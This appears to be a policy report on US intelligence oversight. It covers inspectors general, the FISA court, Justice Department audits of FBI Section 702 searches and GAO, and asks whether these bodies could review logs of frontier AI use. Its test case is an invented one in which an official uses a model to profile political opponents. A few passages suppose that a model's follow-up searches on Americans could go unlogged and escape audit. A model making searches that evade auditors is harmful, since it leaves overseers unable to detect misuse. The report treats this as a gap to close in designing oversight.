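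One of the rejected complaints alleged that a former employee had told a subordinate to collect intelligence on people in the United States or on Americans abroad, in violation of the rules. Witnesses contradicted the account, the agency had no records that supported it, and by all accounts no collection took place. Rejecting the complaint may well have been right, but a spoken order leaves no record to check. If the alleged order had been to a model, a log could have settled whether it was given.

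Eligibility could be a problem for AI companies' staff. One of the two ineligible complainants worked for an employer that did not count as part of the intelligence community, and the office instead passed the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer who maintains a model only for a military command might be ineligible for the same reason.

### Dismissals and vacancies

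Only the president can remove the inspectors general for the intelligence community and the CIA. The president must give the intelligence committees "detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days before removing either one. Congress set the same requirement for the other presidentially appointed inspectors general.

On 24 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately. The emails cited "changing priorities" and gave no individual reasons. Storch, who had moved from the NSA to the Defense Department in December 2022, was among those dismissed. Eight of those dismissed sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because the president could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

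The ruling leaves inspectors general with little protection. A month's notice would give senators time to object and might let an inspector general finish a report or secure a copy of a log, but it would not prevent the firing. An inspector general who found that someone close to the president had ordered the forty profiles would have to weigh the risk of being fired.

The Senate confirmed Trump's nominees for three of the most important posts during 2025: Fox for the intelligence community, Peter Thomson for the CIA and Platte Moring for the Defense Department. The NSA went much longer without a confirmed inspector general. Kevin Gerrity became acting head of the office after Storch left and still held that role in spring 2025.

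Vacancies matter because an acting official has less standing to challenge an agency's leaders. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that a team Gabbard had created, the Director's Initiatives Group, was seeking emails and chat logs from several intelligence agencies and planned to analyse them with AI. Zoe Lofgren and five other House Democrats wrote to Tamara Johnson, then the intelligence community's acting inspector general, asking her to investigate whether the group was screening analysts for political loyalty (Office of Rep. Lofgren, 2025). They also asked whether it had searched for Americans' communications without a warrant, and whether the AI tools might combine data that agencies must keep apart.

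This is the closest public parallel to the invented case, although the allegations remain unproven. The inspector general's public list of projects for the six months to March 2026 includes no named review of the group, but it does include a "sensitive inspection" of an unnamed program. In the June statement, however, Fox described the group as one of the "alternative mechanisms" that arose because inspectors general had been too passive.

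### What inspectors general have examined in AI so far

Inspectors general were examining intelligence agencies' use of AI before ChatGPT was released. In August 2020, the Defense Department's inspector general announced an evaluation of AI at the NSA, but later ended it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration* (2021) restarted the work with the NSA's inspector general. The two offices planned to assess whether the NSA was following Pentagon and intelligence community guidance as it brought AI into signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications and other electronic signals.

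The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 17 October 2022 and is classified, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General published a short summary. The evaluation found that the NSA had taken steps to integrate AI but needed to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and its requirements for documenting AI tools. It made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Pentagon.

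Those findings matter for usage logs because an inspector general cannot ask for the logs of a tool that is missing from the inventory. A second audit of AI at the NSA, which Congress had ordered, appeared in the six months to March 2025 and examined how well the agency was developing and adopting AI, and what was holding it back. The auditors described the NSA's system for governing AI as "still evolving" and found that the agency could strengthen oversight of it.

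In February 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general completed a classified joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had integrated Maven, a system that runs frontier models. In June the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on whether officials had carried out the recommendations still open from that evaluation and four earlier ones.

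Judging by the public summaries, all of this work concerned policies, inventories and procurement, and none of it involved auditors reading what users had asked a model to do. The inspectors general already have the legal right to read these requests and would not need a new law, but they would need staff who can interpret the logs. Fox's office covers about 120,000 people and had 30 investigations open in March 2026, most of them into alleged retaliation, employee misconduct and false timesheets.

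## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court: judges who depend on government reports

The FISA court can order an intelligence agency to stop using data, which neither a congressional committee nor an inspector general can do. But it has no investigators. Almost everything its judges know about how agencies carry out the surveillance the court approves comes from those agencies and the Justice Department.

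### Judges, orders and yearly approvals

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses the court's 11 members from sitting federal judges. They serve for up to seven years, keep their ordinary caseloads and take turns hearing surveillance matters in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) describes two main kinds of approval.

To wiretap someone inside the United States, the government must submit a sworn application for an individual order. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account to be tapped. The judge may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as campaigning. To wiretap the forty organisers and donors in the invented case, the government would need evidence against each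 of them.

Under Section 702, the court approves whole surveillance programs for up to a year at a time. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification with rules for choosing foreign targets, for keeping and sharing Americans' information, and for searching what the agencies have collected. A judge decides whether the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the judges do not learn which people the agencies will target.

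Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court's most recent approval, reportedly from March 2026, remains in force for a year, and the court keeps its oversight powers during that time. The administration asked Congress in November to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, it was undecided whether the annual defence bill would do so.

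Normally only the government is present at hearings. Companies that receive orders can challenge them. The court also keeps a list of at least five outside advisers, called amici curiae, and a judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge considers an appointment inappropriate. An amicus can argue that the government has misread the law but can't go into an agency to check the government's facts.

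In an ordinary criminal case, a defence lawyer has a strong incentive to challenge the government's account. In February 2025, in the prosecution of Agron Hasbajrami, a federal district court in New York became the first court to require a warrant for searching Section 702 data for an American's communications (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The FISA court had for years approved rules that allowed such searches without a warrant. In March 2026 the case was before an appeals court, where either the government's appeal or the defendant's could change the outcome.

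### How the court learns of a violation

The court's rules require the government to correct any false statement it has made to a judge and to report violations of an order once it discovers them. Typically, an agency's compliance staff or Justice Department lawyers reviewing the agency's work find a problem, and the department notifies the court. The judge can then ask written questions, hold a hearing and demand further reports. The government also files quarterly compliance reports for Section 702.

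All of this depends on someone in the executive branch noticing what happened and recognising it as a violation. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told *The Washington Post* in August 2013 that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received and had no capacity to investigate noncompliance. Other courts are in the same position, as Walton noted, but in most of them the opposing side looks for violations and complains about them.

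Once judges know of a problem, they can refuse or narrow an approval, restrict access to data, or require new procedures. A separate law makes it a crime to use information knowing that it came from unauthorised electronic surveillance, which gives the court leverage over data an agency already holds.

### The phone-records alert list

From May 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect telephone companies' call records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, but not what they said, and nearly all of them concerned people who were not under investigation. The court required the NSA to limit its searches to numbers for which it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism.

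The NSA also ran an automated alert list, which compared each day's new records with phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), Walton recorded that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 had met the standard. The NSA had made these comparisons since the program began, and had repeatedly assured the court in its reports that the numbers met the standard.

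The problem surfaced after Justice Department lawyers attended an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009, according to a Department of Justice memorandum (2009). The department notified the court six days later. In a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court order (2009), Walton asked who in the executive branch had known that the list contained unapproved numbers, and when each had found out.

The NSA answered that some of its staff believed the restriction covered only "archived" data, not newly arrived records. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", since it would let the agency avoid the rule by choosing when to archive data. There was also plenty of ordinary confusion. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first inaccurate description in 2006 had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and nobody corrected it. The agency admitted that no single person had a complete technical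 understanding of the system.

Walton's order also describes 31 analysts who searched the call records in April 2008 without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Afterwards, two analysts searched with another 280 unchecked numbers.

Walton concluded that the court had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor the program and could no longer do so with confidence. He let the NSA keep collecting the records because officials had sworn that they were vital, but he required its analysts to get the court's permission for each search unless someone's life was in imminent danger. The court lifted that restriction in September 2009, after the NSA reviewed the whole system.

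This failure could easily recur with an AI application. If an agency connects a model to a dozen databases, the lawyer describing it to a judge may not know which ones the model reads automatically. A usage log that recorded each retrieval would let someone check the description, if they had both documents and thought to compare them.

### Misinformed about internet collection

In April 2011 the government asked the court to renew its Section 702 approvals. On 2 May, in a letter headed "Clarification", it disclosed that the NSA's collection from the internet's main cables was much broader than the court had understood. The agency could not always pick out single messages, so it collected whole "transactions", which might contain many messages, such as the list of emails that loads when someone opens an inbox. If one message in a transaction mentioned a target's address, the NSA got the rest,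 including messages between Americans inside the United States. It had done this since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008.

Judge John Bates spent five months questioning the government about the NSA's collection of messages. In response, the NSA examined by hand a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million it had collected in six months. Of the 5,081 that contained several messages, ten included a message sent entirely within the United States. This implied that the NSA was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions with a domestic message each year.

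Bates then asked about transactions containing a single message. The NSA did further work but gave no estimate. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, he applied the rate from the bundles and calculated that the agency might be collecting up to 46,000 more purely domestic messages a year. He acknowledged that no one could know the true number because there was too much material to review in full.

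The court ruled that the NSA's rules for handling these bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Bates also wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection program. The earlier two concerned the phone records and a program that gathered data about internet messages. Virtually every record from the internet program included something the court had not authorised.

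The NSA wrote stricter rules, and *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (Bates, 2011) approved them that November. The agency later purged data from its past overcollection, and *Memorandum Opinion* (Bates, 2012) found that the new measures made the program lawful.

The 2011 review is a useful model for AI logs because it shows that judges without investigators can still get evidence from raw records. They can press an agency to draw a random sample, question the method and do their own calculations. But NSA employees read the sample, and the court began asking questions only because the government had sent the letter.

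### A late disclosure in 2016

One of the stricter rules banned analysts from searching this cable data for known Americans. On 24 October 2016, two days before a ruling on another renewal was due, the government told the court that analysts had broken the ban much more often than previously reported. The NSA's inspector general had found improper searches from the first three months of 2015. The government had not mentioned the inspector general's work at a hearing on 4 October, an omission Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

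The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) blames human error and poor design. Some tools searched the cable data automatically unless the analyst opted out. The reviews had also left out systems not connected to the NSA's system for auditing searches, and in March 2017 the agency was still trying to identify every tool that could reach the data. An inspector general had found part of the problem but could not audit searches in systems that the audit records did not cover.

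Collyer twice postponed her ruling to get more information. According to ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, the previous year's approvals stayed in force during the delays. The delays therefore hurt the government less than it might seem, although it still risked a refusal. In March 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and agreed to destroy most of the raw cable data it held. Collyer approved the narrower program and allowed analysts to search its data for information about Americans under the same conditions as other Section 702 data.

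The emptywheel post *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer’s Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion* criticised the ruling, though its author thinks better of the court than most civil libertarians do. Its complaints included the lack of any sign of an amicus and of any consequences for the NSA. The first complaint is strong, since an amicus could have argued against opening the remaining data to searches for information about Americans. The second seems overstated, because the agency lost a form of collection it had used for years, although the court punished nobody for the late disclosure.

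### The Carter Page applications

The 2009, 2011 and 2017 opinions concerned programs too large for judges to examine every search. The case of Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser, shows that a judge can also be misled about a single person. The FBI suspected Page of working with Russia. Four judges approved surveillance of him between October 2016 and June 2017, and the government never charged him with a crime.

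In December 2019 Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that the CIA had approved Page as a contact, or that he had told the CIA about some of his dealings with Russians. It also had not disclosed that an important source for the allegations against him had contradicted them. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the CIA, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

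Horowitz found no evidence in documents or testimony that political bias caused the FBI to open the investigation, but he was not satisfied with the explanations for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis.

Horowitz's office then reviewed 29 other applications from several FBI field offices. Agents are supposed to keep a file supporting each factual statement in an application. The FBI could not find the file for four applications, and the other 25 averaged about 20 apparent errors or unsupported statements. Many were minor, and the Justice Department later told the court it considered only a handful material, but they showed that the problem went beyond one politically charged case.

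The court learned the extent of the Page errors from the inspector general's report. The Federation of American Scientists lists the two orders that followed. On 17 December 2019 the court told the government to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate. On 5 March 2020 it ordered further measures and barred FBI and Justice Department staff under disciplinary or criminal review over the Page applications from working on new ones.

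### Approval rates and the case for the court

By the end of 2012 the court had rejected only 11 of about 34,000 surveillance applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Walton (2013) objected in letters to Congress that the annual figures count only final applications. The court's staff lawyers first read a draft and tell the government about the judge's doubts, so the government can add facts, accept limits or withdraw. When the court tracked the effects of its review for three months in 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Walton conceded that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

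A figure of about one in four suggests that the court is not a rubber stamp. But revision works best when something in the draft looks wrong. A judge could question a weak claim about Page, but had no way to ask about a CIA relationship that the FBI had left out.

Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, defended the wider system in expert testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird, concluding that compliance reporting was timely and reliable. But *FISA Violations*, a critical survey of the court's rulings, points out that judges have repeatedly complained of late notice. The public record supports Swire in that the government did eventually report serious violations that embarrassed it, but it does not support his claim that reporting was timely. The NSA had misused the alert list for more than two and a half years before the court heard about it, and the problem with internet bundles was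 older than Section 702.

Outsiders usually find out even later. The court's March 2025 opinion on Section 702 became public that September, according to ODNI (2025). EPIC sued to obtain the March 2026 opinion, which the government had not published.

### What the court could do with AI logs

The court would have no legal role in most classified AI systems even if it received every usage log, because using a model to analyse information is not in itself surveillance under the 1978 law.

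| Use of a frontier model | The court's role |
|---|---|
| Drafting an application to wiretap someone in the United States | Rules on the application |
| Searching Section 702 messages for an American | Approves the search rules and receives reports of violations |
| Analysing location data bought from a broker | None |
| Analysing messages intercepted abroad under the president's own authority | Generally none |
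| Choosing targets for a military strike abroad | None |

A log could help the court if an FBI agent used a model to summarise a case file for a surveillance application and the model left out evidence in the target's favour. The court would otherwise see only the result, while the log would show what evidence the model had received and what it had omitted. A judge could ask for the log while considering the application, without any general power to inspect AI systems.

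If the official in the invented case worked at the FBI, they would need the deputy director's approval to search the Section 702 messages using the name of a political candidate or organisation. But the law defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications. If a model instead read through a large batch of messages and picked out everything relevant to an election campaign, an agency lawyer might argue that it had not run a query. This argument would resemble the NSA's distinction between archived and incoming records, and the court might reject it just as firmly, but only if someone told the judge how the tool worked.

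Congress could extend the court's jurisdiction, but it would be difficult. The Constitution limits federal courts to deciding cases, and judges have long justified the FISA court's secret hearings partly by comparing them with applications for search warrants. A standing duty to audit AI use, with no application to rule on, would look more like an inspector general's job and might well face a constitutional challenge. Military operations abroad would be the hardest area to add, because judges are reluctant to supervise the president's conduct of a war.

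The court would also need engineers, and investigators who could find out what happened after a suspicious session. Its judges and their small group of lawyers could not read AI logs in bulk, and neither could the committees' staff.

Approving AI use in advance would require very different work from such a court than inspecting it afterwards. Judges could hardly approve each prompt, but they could approve an agency's rules for using AI on particular data, much as they approve Section 702 procedures. This could stop a bad design before the agency connects the model. But the judges would still be relying on the agency's description, and an official who wanted to profile political opponents would leave that out of the proposal.

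Inspecting logs afterwards can't prevent the profiles, and the official may have used them by then, but it lets a reviewer compare what an agency said it would do with what it did. A court could combine advance approval with later inspection by approving the rules for a year and making renewal depend on a random sample of logs, chosen and read by people outside the agency. Section 702 is the most natural place to try this, because the court already reviews those search rules each year. If Congress does not restore the law before the current approval expires in 2027, that yearly review will end, and the government will generally have to seek individual orders instead.

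## Audits of FBI searches, and the searches that were never logged

The closest existing equivalent to a review of AI logs is the system for checking how the FBI searches messages collected under Section 702. The FBI must log, justify and get approval for each US-person query, a search that uses a name, phone number or other term tied to an American citizen, permanent resident or US organisation. Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI read the logs and report violations to the FISA court and Congress. They have caught a great many improper searches but missed an unknown number because one FBI tool did not log its searches.

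In 2024, the FBI received messages from only about 3.67% of the government's Section 702 targets, those relevant to its open national security investigations. Even so, between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched this material in the year from April 2024, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

### From the search box to the court

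Suppose an FBI analyst wants to search for one of the forty people in the invented case. The FBI's system leaves out Section 702 messages unless the analyst chooses to include them. The analyst must then state whether the search term identifies an American. If the term does, an FBI lawyer must approve the search first, except in emergencies that could cause death or serious injury. The analyst enters the lawyer's name, the date of approval and the specific facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence. The system keeps these entries with the search term and the analyst's identity.

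The deputy director must approve searches on political candidates, elected officials, journalists, and political organisations and their prominent members. A senior campaign aide would probably count as prominent, but an ordinary donor might not.

Most of these rules are in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, although the FBI had already adopted several of them. The act also required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search labelled as a U.S.-person query. The department's National Security Division does these audits. It cannot search the FBI's systems itself, so the FBI sends it the logs each week. When an entry is unclear, the division's lawyers email the analyst or ask the FBI's internal auditors, who also check these searches.

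The division must report every violation it finds to the FISA court, and the department includes them in its twice-yearly reports to Congress. If anyone searches for a member of Congress, the FBI director must promptly notify that member and the congressional leadership, unless doing so would impede an investigation.

The FBI decides on any punishment. An employee who negligently runs an improper search loses access until they retrain, and a third case within two years can end their access permanently. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI ruled on more than 800 matters and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

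The act bars political appointees from approving the most sensitive searches, but the FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino, a conservative commentator, became deputy director in March 2025. Although he had not been a career FBI employee, the bureau appointed him to a career position, so the bar did not apply to him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no violations of the bar in the period it reviewed, which included only the first month of Bongino's tenure.

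Bongino's predecessor, Paul Abbate, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests, some because of "optics". The FBI keeps no record of requests that a deputy director refuses. The inspector general recommended keeping one and said a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general had the better argument, because a record of refused requests would show who tried to search for political figures and whether the deputy director applied the same standard to each party.

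### The improper searches behind the rules

From about 2016 the division's audits found a growing number of improper searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an employee ran a long list of names at once with a single justification. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also noted that the FBI, unlike the NSA and the CIA, did not make its staff explain searches for Americans in writing, which made its searches harder to audit.

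The FBI first responded by giving analysts a menu of prewritten reasons for a search. The court doubted that choosing one counted as stating facts, and in late 2021 the FBI began requiring analysts to write their own explanation before they saw the results. Some analysts found ways to read the results without writing anything, so in September 2023 the FBI began requiring the explanation before the search.

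Meanwhile, FBI employees had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and members of Congress. They had also run a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran it said that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department auditors could test that claim because they had the list of search terms, and they found that only eight had enough of a connection to foreign influence to justify a search. The analyst's explanation closely resembles the one in the invented case, in which the official calls the profiling a counterintelligence check.

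*The Washington Post* reported in May 2023, citing a newly released court opinion, that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. A single bad batch job could produce thousands, so the total is a poor measure of how many employees broke the rules. Many of the searches were also accidental, because until 2021 the FBI's systems included Section 702 messages by default and employees often searched them without realising it.

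### Counting the searches

The government's figures for U.S.-person queries have fallen enormously, but it has also changed how it counts them. It used to count every search, and now it counts each search term once, however many times employees used it.

| Year, ending in November | Every search | Each term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
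| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The rows for 2021 and 2022 show that the change in counting explains only a small part of the fall. The 2021 figure was also unusually high, mostly because the FBI ran batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. The year before, the FBI used 852,894 terms.

The 2025 figure comes from a letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Searches for evidence that could help the defense, which prosecutors must give to defendants, grew much faster than the rest, from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants a warrant requirement for FBI searches of Americans' data, told The American Prospect (2026) that either the FBI had become much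 more diligent about defendants' rights or employees were misusing the category.

The suspicion is reasonable, because the 2024 act bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and this is one of the few exceptions. But a lawyer must approve any search made under the exception, and FBI technical staff run it for the agents. Nobody has published evidence of misuse.

### What the audits found

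In the year after the act passed, the National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 U.S.-person queries, counting repeats, and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. In 68 of these, the search did not meet the legal standard for running a query. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that 37 of the 68 were typing errors and 13 were searches that the analyst had failed to narrow as planned. In the other 18, the analyst lacked enough facts to justify the search. Most of the remaining violations were searches run without the required lawyer's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule.

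The division judged that 9.4% of the searches it reviewed failed the legal test in 2021, and 3.1% in 2022. The inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of earlier years appeared to have stopped, but warned that one good year could not show that the problem was over. The inspector general's staff relied on the division's judgements and did not check individual searches themselves.

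Some offices also did worse than the average. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion summarised reviews of 17 FBI field divisions. Across all 17, 0.9% of 19,364 searches failed the legal test, but in one division 11.6% did.

A bigger weakness is that the full audit covers only searches that the analyst has labelled as involving an American. The division only samples the rest. In one set of reviews, it examined 10,667 searches labelled as foreign and found that 64 were really about Americans. Most of these mistakes look innocent, and one employee relying on outdated guidance made dozens of them. But one of the six employees whom the FBI found negligent had deliberately mislabelled a search to see the results without writing a justification. An official with something to hide could do the same, with a fair chance that the search would not be sampled.

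### The filter that left no log

The "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main search system let an agent select a case file, or a foreign target's phone number or email address, and see a list of "participants", the people who had been in contact with that target. The drop-down version also showed how often each participant appeared. The agent could pick a participant and read that person's communications, even if the person was American.

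The FBI did not treat this as a query, apparently because it saw the filter as sorting results that an earlier search had already found. The National Security Division eventually concluded that each selection ran a new search of the raw messages, with the participant's account as the search term. An agent could start by searching for a foreign target, which generally needed no lawyer's approval, and then choose an American from the list. The system did not prompt the agent for a label, an approval or a reason, and did not record the search.

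The division learned of the filter in about August 2024 and promptly told the court. Its lawyers cannot log in to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI employees use it during office reviews and training visits, and have noticed other troublesome functions this way. The logs would not have revealed the filter, because the searches were not in them.

The division then took months to decide whether the filter's searches were queries. It gave the court its conclusion on 7 February 2025, and the FBI switched the filter off at the division's direction. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved Section 702 for another year on 18 March. Its opinion quotes the division's admission that it "does not presently have access to historical data" that would show whether the searches were lawful. The division was still working with the FBI to find out what records might exist. Later in 2025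 the FBI rebuilt the filter so that the system logs each selection and presents the usual questions, and turned it back on with the division's agreement.

The division estimated that most of the unlogged searches would have met the legal test, because each one narrowed an earlier search that was probably proper. That is plausible, but a good reason to read a foreign target's messages does not always justify singling out one American who wrote to them. The division also found no sign that agents had used the filter on politicians or journalists, but this is weak reassurance because, without a log, there was little evidence to find.

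The compliance rate of 98.6% therefore covers only the searches that the FBI logged and labelled as involving Americans. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown, and that earlier totals may also be incomplete because nobody has disclosed how long the filter was in use. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a real improvement. Typing errors and missing approvals fell among the searches that auditors could see. Agents used the filter to pick people from lists, so it could not have produced anything like the old batch jobs on thousands of names.

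The same problem could arise with an AI system that has access to messages. A model might search for a foreign target, read the results and then search for an American who seemed relevant. If the engineers had set the software to log only the first search, the auditors would see a proper search for a foreigner but not the search for the American.

Logs can also create a privacy problem. The FBI monitors what employees do on their computers, and it believes the monitoring records probably contain some raw Section 702 messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the FBI had not recently enforced the required training for people with access to those records. The court did not think this seriously threatened privacy, because the records were likely to contain so little of the material. An AI log that saved every retrieved document would contain far more, and the agency would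 need rules on who could read it and when to delete it.

### Fewer searches, and the fear of audits

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they worried that agents might be missing threats because they were running fewer searches. They blamed the fall on "audit fatigue", paperwork and fear of discipline. Some employees called the loss of access "FISA jail", and witnesses said that colleagues sometimes decided a search was not worth the trouble. Many searches return nothing, which probably adds to their reluctance.

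The evidence for audit fatigue is thin. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves; they had only heard about reluctance from others. Nobody has studied why the number of searches fell. The largest drop came after the FBI stopped including Section 702 messages in searches by default in 2021, years before Congress required an audit of every search. The court saw no other apparent explanation for that drop. Many of the searches that disappeared had been unintentional.

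The drop of more than 90% between 2023 and 2024 is harder to explain this way. It coincided with the new approval rule and the full audits, so reluctance may well have contributed. Some agents could also have found what they needed through the filter without running a logged search, but this can't be checked because the records are missing.

Part of the burden was avoidable, because two offices reviewed every U.S.-person search and could both send questions to the same analyst. The FBI's own auditors were short-staffed, with three employees and three contractors in the unit that did this work and more than a dozen vacancies. In spring 2025 the bureau eliminated their office's senior post and moved the office into its Inspection Division. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep reviewing every search and that the FBI's auditors look at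 other things. Several employees said the checks after a search were not a great burden, which suggests that a single well-run audit would not discourage many people from doing their jobs.

### The March 2026 opinion

The FISA court renewed its approval of Section 702 on 17 March 2026 and, according to press reports, also objected to more filter tools. The opinion is still secret, so the following account of its contents relies on journalists' reports and on groups that cite them.

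On 9 April, *The New York Times* described the ruling, using unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to members of Congress. According to The American Prospect's account of that story, the judge objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process raw messages, and ordered the agencies to redesign the tools to follow the rules for searches about Americans. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relied on the same story. The administration wanted Congress to renew the law, so its talking points are unlikely to have exaggerated the judge's objections.

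The Brennan Center, citing the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, wrote that the FBI had been using a second filter much like the first, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools. If this is right, the second case is more troubling, because the auditors had not known about the filter in 2024, whereas in 2026 they would have known about a similar tool and accepted that its searches did not need to be logged as queries. An outside auditor adds little protection when it shares the agency's reading of the rules, and here that reading stood until a judge rejected it.

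The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the *Times*, reported that the Justice Department was appealing the ruling. An appeal would go to a special review court that also works mostly in secret.

The published opinion of March 2025 had already described a possible problem at the NSA. One system let analysts search Section 702 messages with identifiers that the agency had chosen for surveillance under the president's authority, without confirming that each search met the court-approved test. The government argued that its internal policies made these searches lawful. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not think the information it had been given fully supported this conclusion and ordered a further explanation.

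Congress debated renewing Section 702 while the March 2026 opinion had no public version. The campaign group Demand Progress claimed in April that virtually no members of Congress had access to the opinion. In late April Senator Ron Wyden tried to make its release a condition of a 45-day extension of the law. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected, but he and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, wrote to the administration asking it to publish the opinion within 15 days, which it did not do.

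The American Prospect reports that the government has 180 days to review and release FISA court opinions that contain significant legal interpretations. The government published the March 2025 opinion after 178 days. The deadline for the 2026 opinion passed on 13 September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misuse of Section 702. The claim that it broke the law looks strong if the opinion contains what the press has described, but the claim that it did so to hide misuse is impossible to judge without reading the opinion. EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November, after the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not answered an October Freedom of Information Act request.

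### Searching after the law lapsed

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it for a few weeks, then let it lapse in June. Masnick and Cushing, in *backdoor searches*, blame President Trump for tying its renewal to a voting bill he could not get through Congress.

Surveillance continues under the court's March order, which EPIC says is the only legal document that allows the program to continue. That order is part of the ruling that reportedly criticised the filters, so the public cannot read the terms under which the surveillance now operates.

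The legal duty to audit every U.S.-person query was also temporary. Under the 2024 act, it would end by 20 April 2026, or sooner if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing them all. In September 2025, the FBI told the inspector general that it would keep working with the National Security Division to review every such query. Unless Congress or the court has required the full audit to continue, the Justice Department and the FBI can now choose whether to keep it.

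## The Government Accountability Office and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The lawyers who audit the FBI's searches answer to the same president as the FBI, but two other bodies suggested as possible readers of AI logs are more independent of the agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has thousands of staff, but intelligence agencies have resisted its audits for decades. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a strong right to see secret counterterrorism records, but President Trump removed most of its members in January 2025.

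### GAO's power to demand records

Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires every federal agency to give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, information about its activities, organisation and spending. If an agency stalls, the Comptroller General can send a written request to its head, who has 20 days to hand over the records or explain the refusal. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to Congress and the president, and can sue after another 20 days. GAO can also subpoena a private company for records that a law or agreement entitles it to see. This power could matter where a contractor runs the AI application and keeps the log.

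GAO has sued over access only once, in 2002, for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the Comptroller General had not suffered an injury that entitled him to sue, and GAO did not appeal. A 2017 law reaffirmed GAO's power to sue. But GAO may not sue over records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In the invented case, the official's "counterintelligence" label would probably prevent GAO from suing.

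### The dispute over intelligence agencies

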